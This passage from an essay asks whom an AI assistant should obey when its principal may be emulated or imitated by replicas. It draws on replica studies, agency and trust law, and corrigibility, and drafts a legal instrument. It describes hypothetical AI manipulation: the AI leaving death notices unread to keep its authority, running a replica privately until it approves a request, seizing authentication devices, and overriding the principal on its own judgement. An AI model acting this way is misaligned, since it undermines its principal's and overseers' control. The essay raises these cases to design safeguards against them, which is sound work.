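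Personal data weakens the objection in principle, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that it would in practice. Peng's replicas had over 500 answers from each person and were no more accurate than replicas with 14 demographic facts. A hospital could give a model everything Ana ever wrote and still get the preferences of a typical woman her age. This evidence is indirect, since Peng and colleagues weren't predicting treatment decisions and mostly put people's answers in a prompt rather than training the model on them.

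*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI tool. The dilemma in its title can be applied to Ana. If she once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her sister needs someone to find the message, not a model to imitate her. If she never wrote about it, the model has to predict her wishes from her remarks on other subjects, and replicas seem to do worst at that kind of prediction.

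A defender could answer that useful clues may be scattered across thousands of messages, too many for her sister to read in a week at the hospital. Language models can combine such clues to some extent. Park and colleagues give the example of inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, which is easier than working out how someone would weigh pain against a few more months of life.

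The better defence is that a predictor only has to be more accurate than a distressed relative, who may also be guessing. Researchers could test this by asking people while they are well which treatments they would want, then comparing their answers with predictions from a relative, a personalised model and a guess based on the most common choice. If the model were no more accurate than that guess, access to Ana's messages would make it seem to know her without improving its predictions.

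*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Even if it were always right, its predictions would matter because doctors and relatives had accepted a duty to follow the patient's wishes, and the surrogate would still make the decision.

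### Speaking for the dead

After Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, his family used AI to recreate his face and voice in a video for his killer's sentencing in an Arizona court. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the figure addressed the killer and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister wrote the words, so the figure spoke as him but was not a replica that predicted what he would say.

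The judge said he loved the video and imposed ten and a half years, although the prosecutor had asked for nine, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Sestra nechala AI mluvit hlasem mrtvého bratra u soudu*. On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing. The court described the video as a depiction of Pelkey's thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", and held that the video had removed the distinction between what relatives believed he would say and what the judge heard as his own words.

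The figure had introduced itself as an AI version of Pelkey, so disclosure alone didn't prevent the problem. His sister could have told the court that she thought he would forgive the man, and the judge could have weighed that as her opinion. An AI could make the same mistake if it receives an order in Ana's voice, signed with her name, and treats it as hers when it came from somebody's model of her.

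Replicas of the dead have also appeared with clear permission. The film *As Deep as the Grave* uses AI to recreate the actor Val Kilmer, who died before he could play his part. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) reports that his estate agreed and was paid, and that his family believes he would have wanted the role. Although the replica looked and sounded like Kilmer, it performed a script, and the estate, not the replica, had authority over the contract.

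### Evidence, delegate or Ana herself

Suppose Ana is in a coma, and a replica trained on twenty years of her messages tells her AI to keep her shares. The AI could treat the instruction as evidence of what Ana would want, as an order from her delegate, or as an order from Ana herself.

The experiments support using a replica as evidence, but only as weak evidence on unfamiliar or unusual questions. The AI should first look for anything Ana said about selling the shares, since people's own earlier answers were far more informative than their replicas. It should also consider what the average person in her position would do, and take note if the replica gives a different answer and can cite messages that explain the difference. A hundred runs of the replica wouldn't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because they would all draw on the same messages and model.

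While Ana can still answer, the AI shouldn't use the replica to avoid asking her. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that existing tests mainly show how well replicas predict answers left out of their data. These tests don't establish how far a replica could replace questioning real people in the future.

A delegate's authority comes from being appointed, so the replica could act for Ana without closely resembling her. She might reasonably let a replica decline invitations or renew her insurance, if she could check its decisions and dismiss it. The results give her no good reason to let it approve large sales or decide how much freedom her AI should have. Those choices involve money and unfamiliar circumstances, where replicas have done poorly, and Peng's replicas leaned towards trusting technology.

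A replica would also be unusually easy to manipulate as a delegate. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time. If Ana's AI could run the replica privately, it could try a thousand wordings of a request and submit only the one the replica approved. A human delegate would notice being asked the same thing a thousand times. So a replica that acts as a delegate needs a record of every question put to it, and someone other than the AI should write the important questions.

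None of the experiments supports treating the replica as Ana, because even a perfect score would show only that it resembles her. The replica also has the wrong history to be Ana under most theories of identity. It can recount what she told her sister in March only because she wrote it in a message, so it doesn't remember the conversation, just as Parfit's climber doesn't remember the shout.

A replica could be Ana only on the loosest psychological theory, which accepts any cause of continuity, and even then the replica would need enough of her memories, intentions and beliefs. Survey scores don't measure how many of these it has. But anyone who claims it has enough would have to explain why it captures so little of how people's answers to particular questions differ.

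## Legal instruments that could fix which copies hold authority

A replica can't gain authority over Ana's AI by resembling her, but it might through a document she signs. People already use powers of attorney, trusts and wills to let others act for them after they fall ill or die. The lawyers who designed these instruments assumed that the signer would remain one person, and some of the instruments depend on that assumption more than others.

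### Agency and powers of attorney

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under their control. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants it to act that way. It therefore can't rely on last year's instructions if it knows that she has changed her mind.

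Both parties must be persons. Companies count as persons, but software doesn't, so Ana's AI isn't legally her agent. For her wishes to have legal force, a human, such as her brother, or a company has to hold the power and operate the AI for her.

An ordinary agency traditionally ended if the principal became unable to make decisions, which is when she might need it most. A durable power of attorney continues. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law for US states to adopt, makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise. (NCCUSL is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission.)

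The Act defines a principal as an individual who grants authority to an agent. An agent need only be a "person", which includes companies and trusts. So an emulation would have to convince a court that it was an individual before it could grant a power of attorney, and that it was some kind of person before it could act as Ana's agent.

The Act's definition of incapacity covers someone who can't process information or make decisions, even with technological help. It also covers someone who is missing, in prison or unable to return to the United States. Ana can name someone to decide whether she is incapacitated. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist can certify an impairment, and a lawyer, judge or official can certify that she is missing or detained. The definition doesn't cover Ana if she is healthy and at home but disagrees with her emulation.

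A destructive scan causes a different problem. Under both the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) and the Utah Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent’s authority*, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies. Most US states treat a person as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Slicing up Ana's brain would clearly meet that standard, so a power of attorney that put her emulation in charge would lapse just when the emulation needed it.

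Michigan makes an exception for an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the death. This protects a brother who pays Ana's rent the morning after she dies, before he has heard the news. If the same rule applied to an AI, the AI could prolong its authority by avoiding the news, such as by leaving the laboratory's messages unread. An instrument for an AI should make its authority lapse unless somebody regularly confirms that the principal is alive.

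In Michigan, signing a new power of attorney doesn't revoke an earlier one unless the new one says so. If Ana appointed her brother in January and her emulation, passing as Ana, appointed a stranger in October, both men could present a bank with documents that looked valid. NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act also generally gives a photocopy of a power of attorney the same effect as the original, which is convenient as long as the person who signed it hasn't been copied too.

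### Wills, trusts and advance directives

A will takes effect at death, so it would still be valid after a destructive scan. Ana could use one to leave her shares to the emulation, but only if the emulation could legally own property. Otherwise her executor would have to give them to someone else.

A trust is more promising. Ana would transfer the shares to a trustee, who would manage them under her written terms and could continue for decades after her death. The terms could direct the trustee to operate the AI and follow a particular emulation's instructions, so the emulation would not need to own anything.

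The beneficiary of a trust can normally sue a trustee who ignores its terms, but an emulation might not be able to. Many US states allow trusts for a purpose, such as caring for a pet, with a human appointed to enforce them, though these trusts can often last only a limited number of years. Paying for an emulation's computer might qualify as such a purpose.

An advance directive sets out which medical treatment a person would want, or names someone else to decide for them. It presupposes a living patient. Ana could use one to refuse treatment that would delay a scan, but it wouldn't determine whom her AI should obey on Tuesday.

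| Instrument | What it requires of Ana | After a destructive scan | Could it put an emulation in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency | One living person with capacity | Ends | Only while Ana lives, if the emulation counts as a person |
| Durable power of attorney | One living person | Ends | Only while Ana lives, if the emulation counts as a person |
| Advance directive | One living body | Has nothing left to govern | No |
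| Will | Her death | Takes effect | Only over property that it could own |
| Trust | Property transferred to a trustee | Continues | Indirectly, through the trustee |

### Digital assets and digital replicas

Most US states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law on what happens to people's accounts and files when they die or lose capacity. If Ana uses a company's tool to say who should have access to her account, that choice comes first. Her will, trust or power of attorney comes next, followed by the company's terms of service.

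California has updated its standard power of attorney form to match. The Beverly Hills Bar Association's *September 2026 Legal Updates* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 the form will let people give an agent power over their digital assets, with or without the contents of their electronic messages. Terms of service may still override these powers. According to CalMatters, the bill also lets people name successor agents, which would help Ana if her brother died first.

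The 2015 model law defines a digital asset as an electronic record in which an individual has a right or interest. A stored scan of Ana's brain could meet that definition. The emulation might then be an asset in Ana's estate, and her executor might have the power to delete it.

Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss a similar situation in the television comedy *Upload*, in which companies can edit, slow down or delete uploaded people depending on each person's membership plan and whether they have paid. They say this raises questions of copyright, contract and human rights. For Ana's AI, such an arrangement would mean that whoever paid the hosting bill could control her successor.

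In 2024 California passed two laws on digital replicas, covering realistic imitations of someone's voice or appearance. One limits contracts that let companies replace a living performer's work with a replica, and the other restricts replicas of certain dead people without the consent of whoever holds their rights. A model that wrote text messages in Ana's style would probably fall outside both laws. Even where they apply, permission to create a replica doesn't give the replica authority to act for the person it imitates.

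### Whether the law recognises emulations

None of the instruments above mentions emulations, and the closest legislation concerns AI in general. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising such personhood in 2024. A court applying either law would have to decide whether a program that reproduces a human brain counts as AI, and both answers seem arguable.

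The Uniform Law Commission doesn't seem close to a model law on copies of people. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) lists four new acts, and none appears from its title to deal with the subject. One covers conflicts between different places' laws on trusts and estates, which could matter indirectly if Ana's trust were in Michigan and her emulation ran on a server in Utah.

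Legal writers have mostly discussed what status emulations ought to have. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) argues that lawyers need to consider the implications of granting emulations personhood. According to IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded*, most lawyers who had considered the idea objected that a person must have a body and human parents. On that view, an emulation might do useful work but would be only a simulation of its original. The alternative IEET's piece considers is full human personhood.

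Recognizing an emulation as a legal person wouldn't by itself settle which legal powers it had. A corporation, a child and a competent adult are all legal persons, but only the adult can vote, marry and sign a power of attorney. A recognized emulation might likewise have fewer powers than the human it was copied from.

### Whether Ana can bind a later self

Under her instrument, Ana would decide in January for whoever exists in October. The philosophical debate about whether such decisions are legitimate has mainly concerned dementia.

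In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin defends precedent autonomy, the right of competent people to decide how others will treat them if they later lose competence. His example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted the same picture day after day. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

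He thinks doctors should follow it. Margo still has what he calls experiential interests, such as enjoying her sandwiches. But people also have critical interests, which concern whether their lives go well as a whole by their own standards, and she had decided that living on with dementia would make her life worse. She can no longer make that kind of decision, so her earlier one stands.

Rebecca Dresser disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). People who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and can't change their minds once they find out. Many also care less than Dworkin supposes about whether their lives form a coherent story. Margo is a living patient whose present welfare matters, and Dresser would not let her die of a treatable illness because of a document that means nothing to her now.

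Dresser also points out that Dworkin's argument assumes Margo is the same person who signed the document. If too few psychological connections remain, one person's values may be controlling another person's treatment. Dworkin could reply that Margo is still the same living woman, but then the document's authority depends on the body.

In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a doctor could lawfully carry out euthanasia on a patient with advanced dementia who had requested it in writing while competent. The ruling supports precedent autonomy as law in one country, but it doesn't answer Dresser's objection.

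Neither side's argument applies directly to Ana's emulation, which might be as competent as she ever was. Dworkin gives priority to the earlier decision because the later Margo has lost the ability to make one. By his reasoning, the emulation can cancel what Ana wrote if it is Ana and still has that ability, but if it isn't Ana, it has no such right unless she gave it one. So applying precedent autonomy to a competent emulation requires answering the question of identity that the document was meant to avoid. Dresser's point about ignorance applies more strongly, since nobody who signs such a document can have any experience of being an emulation.

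Self-binding psychiatric directives are a closer comparison for the edited copy. A person with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will feel well and refuse help. Dutch law lets her agree beforehand to compulsory treatment when specified signs appear. In Washington State, she can make a mental health directive that she can't revoke while she lacks capacity. Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom and found that most supported such directives, mainly because they recognised that illness distorted their thinking.

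Ana could similarly write that if anyone edits her emulation to trust the AI more, the AI should ignore the emulation's orders. But the psychiatric patient knows from earlier episodes how her illness affects her judgement, and after she recovers she can say whether the treatment was right and change the directive. Ana has never been edited, and the edited emulation may never return to its earlier state. Her directive therefore needs a definite test, such as a record that somebody changed the file. A description of attitudes she thinks she would never hold is not a good test, because she might come to trust the AI for good reasons.

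### Why today's order usually replaces yesterday's

A 2026 analysis discusses several possible answers to Harms's question about why today's order takes priority over yesterday's. In its example, the principal asks on Monday to get apples every week, then on Tuesday asks for oranges instead.

If Tuesday's principal has priority because she exists and Monday's doesn't, then no past order could have any authority. Every order takes time to arrive, so an AI that obeyed only the present principal would do nothing. It could try to work out whether she still endorsed each order, but an AI that acts on its own estimate of her wishes has a reason to ignore her when it thinks it knows better.

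Tuesday's principal can answer questions and correct mistakes, whereas a note from Monday can't respond to anything she failed to foresee. This difference is more useful than how much she knows. She is usually better informed on Tuesday, but people forget things, and a student who forgets material over the summer holidays doesn't lose authority over an agent. Favouring the better-informed self could also let the AI refuse an order today because she might know better next month.

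The analysis's tentative conclusion is that present orders don't have strict priority. Corrigibility requires that the principal remain able to correct the agent, so that when two orders conflict, the later one eventually prevails. An order may take effect after a short delay, but not after a billion years. An agent that gave every order equal weight would fail badly. If it had heard "apples" on 364 days and "oranges" once, the principal would have to say "oranges" another 364 times before the agent switched.

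It also distinguishes three meanings of "the principal": a person who lasts through time, whoever occupies a moving position such as "the principal 24 hours ago", and the principal at one fixed moment, such as noon on 1 January 2026. An agent that served only the principal at a fixed moment could never accept a correction made after that moment. Corrigibility seems to require serving the person over time, but that doesn't show how to combine her wishes when they change.

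Ana's instrument should say who can give the AI orders at each later time, and leave that person free to give new ones. A document that made the AI serve January's Ana forever would fix its principal at one moment, much as Kosoy's proposal fixes the wishes that the AI pursues. The analysis leaves open whether a principal can order an agent to ignore her future orders. A reasonable compromise is to let her restrict which candidates may give orders and how, as long as someone can always stop the AI.

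The distinction is less helpful once two candidates claim to be the same person over time, because the later order may not be a change of mind. In a related analysis, five people together form one principal and vote on actions A and B in the order A, A, A, A, B. If the AI treats each vote as a new order, B wins only because its supporter spoke last. The AI therefore has to know how many people are speaking before it can tell whether the latest order is a correction.

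### Telling copies apart when they know the same passwords

An emulation of Ana would remember her passwords and the answers to her bank's security questions. A good copy of her mind can recite anything she can, so authentication needs something that is not in her memory.

This is becoming more urgent as signing moves online. Utah has allowed people to sign and notarise powers of attorney and advance directives electronically since 6 May 2026, the National Law Review reports. Remote notaries in the United States often check identity with a document and a quiz about old addresses and loans, and an emulation of Ana would pass the quiz as easily as Ana would.

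Fingerprints would distinguish living Ana from her emulation after a harmless scan, but they would rule out every candidate after a destructive one. A physical security device works in both cases. It contains a secret number, the private key, which it never displays. The AI sends the device a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the AI checks the signature with a matching public key. Ana never learns the private key, so a scan can't copy it from her brain.

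The emulation would still remember where Ana kept the device and its PIN, and could send a courier for it. Someone else should therefore hold the device during the scan and set a new PIN afterwards. The new PIN should be random, because a copy of Ana's mind might guess which number she would choose.

Each candidate needs a separate device so that the AI can tell who sent "sell" and who sent "keep". An emulation's private key could be stored in a chip on the computer that runs it, because copying the emulation to another computer wouldn't copy the chip. If the key were stored in the emulation's own files, every duplicate would have it.

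A valid signature shows only that an order came through a recognised device. A thief may be holding the device, or Ana may be acting under threat. The AI could also gain by controlling the devices, which is de Blanc's objection to defining a goal over an input channel. The AI must therefore not be able to issue or reassign them.

### An outline instrument for Ana

Ana could combine a power of attorney, which works while she is alive, with a trust that takes over when she dies. The time limits below are illustrative.

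1. **Legal form.** Ana's brother holds a durable power of attorney during her life. A trust company takes over at her death. Both must operate the AI under the terms below, which apply whether or not an emulation is Ana.
2. **Triggers.** Living Ana directs the AI while she has capacity, and a scan alone changes nothing. If she loses capacity, her brother directs the AI and may consult an emulation. When she dies, a qualifying emulation gives the orders and the trust company carries out the legal side.
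3. **Qualifying copies.** An emulation qualifies if it comes from a scan on Ana's register and has had no edits except those she approved individually in writing. An emulation that the AI started, selected or edited doesn't qualify, and neither does any replica.
4. **Certification.** A doctor, a lawyer and an independent laboratory each hold a signing device. Any two of them can certify a death, a loss of capacity or a qualifying copy. The AI can't choose or pay them.
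5. **Conflicts.** Any qualifying copy can halt new or irreversible actions while essential payments continue, and all must agree before the AI gains powers. An arbitrator settles other disputes within 30 days.
6. **Revocation.** Ana can change or revoke the document while she has capacity. Orders to stop the AI take effect at once. Orders that widen its powers or add a copy take effect after 14 days, and the certifiers receive notice. After Ana's death, changes need the agreement of the qualifying copies and the trust company.
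7. **Default.** If nobody qualifies, or a weekly confirmation from the certifiers doesn't arrive, the AI makes only essential payments. After 90 days it hands its records to whoever holds legal authority and shuts down.

With the delay in the sixth clause, an AI that persuaded Ana of something one evening would need her to stay persuaded for two weeks. Her approval before a scan also guards against some manipulation of a later copy. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would experience the 14 days as nearly four years. That is a real drawback, but the certifiers need the time to investigate.

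Requiring two certifiers out of three is a compromise between the risk of corruption and the risk of delay. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when Ana dies, at least two will be available about 97 per cent of the time, but all three only about 73 per cent. The certifiers wouldn't be fully independent if the doctor and the lawyer relied on the same laboratory log.

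### How the instrument handles the five cases

| Case | Who directs the AI | Where the instrument could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | The emulation, through the trust company | The emulation may be inaccurate, or unable to enforce the trust |
| Harmless scan | Living Ana | The emulation gains if she dies |
| Gradual replacement | Living Ana, if the law still considers her alive | Doctors may disagree about whether she has died |
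| Edited copy | Nobody, unless Ana approved the edit | An approved edit may have side effects |
| Replica | Whoever already has authority | A copy may be part emulation and part replica |

After a destructive scan, the doctor and the lawyer certify Ana's death, the laboratory and the lawyer certify the emulation, and the trust company takes over. The certifiers check where the emulation came from, but not whether it makes the decisions she would have made. Ana could add a test using choices she recorded before the scan, but she would have to choose a pass mark and say who takes over if the emulation fails. The trust company might also refuse a lawful order, and the emulation might have no right to go to court.

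The harmless scan is easier to handle, because living Ana keeps her authority and has a device that the emulation lacks. But the emulation remembers signing the document and may have expected to wake up in charge. It will also inherit control of the AI when she dies, which gives it a motive to kill her. Human heirs can have the same motive, and the law generally stops a killer from inheriting. Ana should add a rule that no copy qualifies if it helped cause her death. The certifiers should also investigate whether the AI contributed to it.

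Gradual replacement exposes the worst gap. By the end, Ana's heart beats and she talks to her family, but no biological brain tissue remains. Two honest doctors could disagree about whether she is dead, depending on whether they take "brain" in the legal definition of death to mean the living organ, whose functions have all irreversibly stopped, or whatever now performs those functions. If her death were certified, the trust would look for a qualifying emulation, find none on the register, and begin shutting down her AI while she objected.

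Ana could prevent this by writing that a woman who has had approved replacement surgery keeps her authority until her body dies. That would settle what the AI should do, but a court could still declare Ana dead, which would end her brother's power of attorney. The clause also wouldn't limit how much her mind may change, and neither would the Act's test of incapacity, since a completely different person with Ana's body might manage property very well. Ana would still need periodic checks against records from before the first operation.

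The edited copy does not qualify if somebody changed it without her permission. If she agreed to have a grief removed, the certifiers can confirm that the laboratory removed it, but they may not notice that the edit also made the emulation less cautious. The register also has to distinguish edits from ordinary learning. An emulation's stored connections change when it reads a persuasive book, and also when its laboratory adjusts them directly. A log can show which happened if the laboratory records it honestly.

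The instrument excludes replicas, so a model trained on Ana's messages can advise her brother but can't direct the AI. This exclusion works well unless a laboratory uses her messages to repair a damaged scan. If the scan supplied most of her memories and the messages supplied the rest, the result would be partly an emulation and partly a replica. The third clause doesn't set a limit for such repairs, and Ana would have to set one before the scan.
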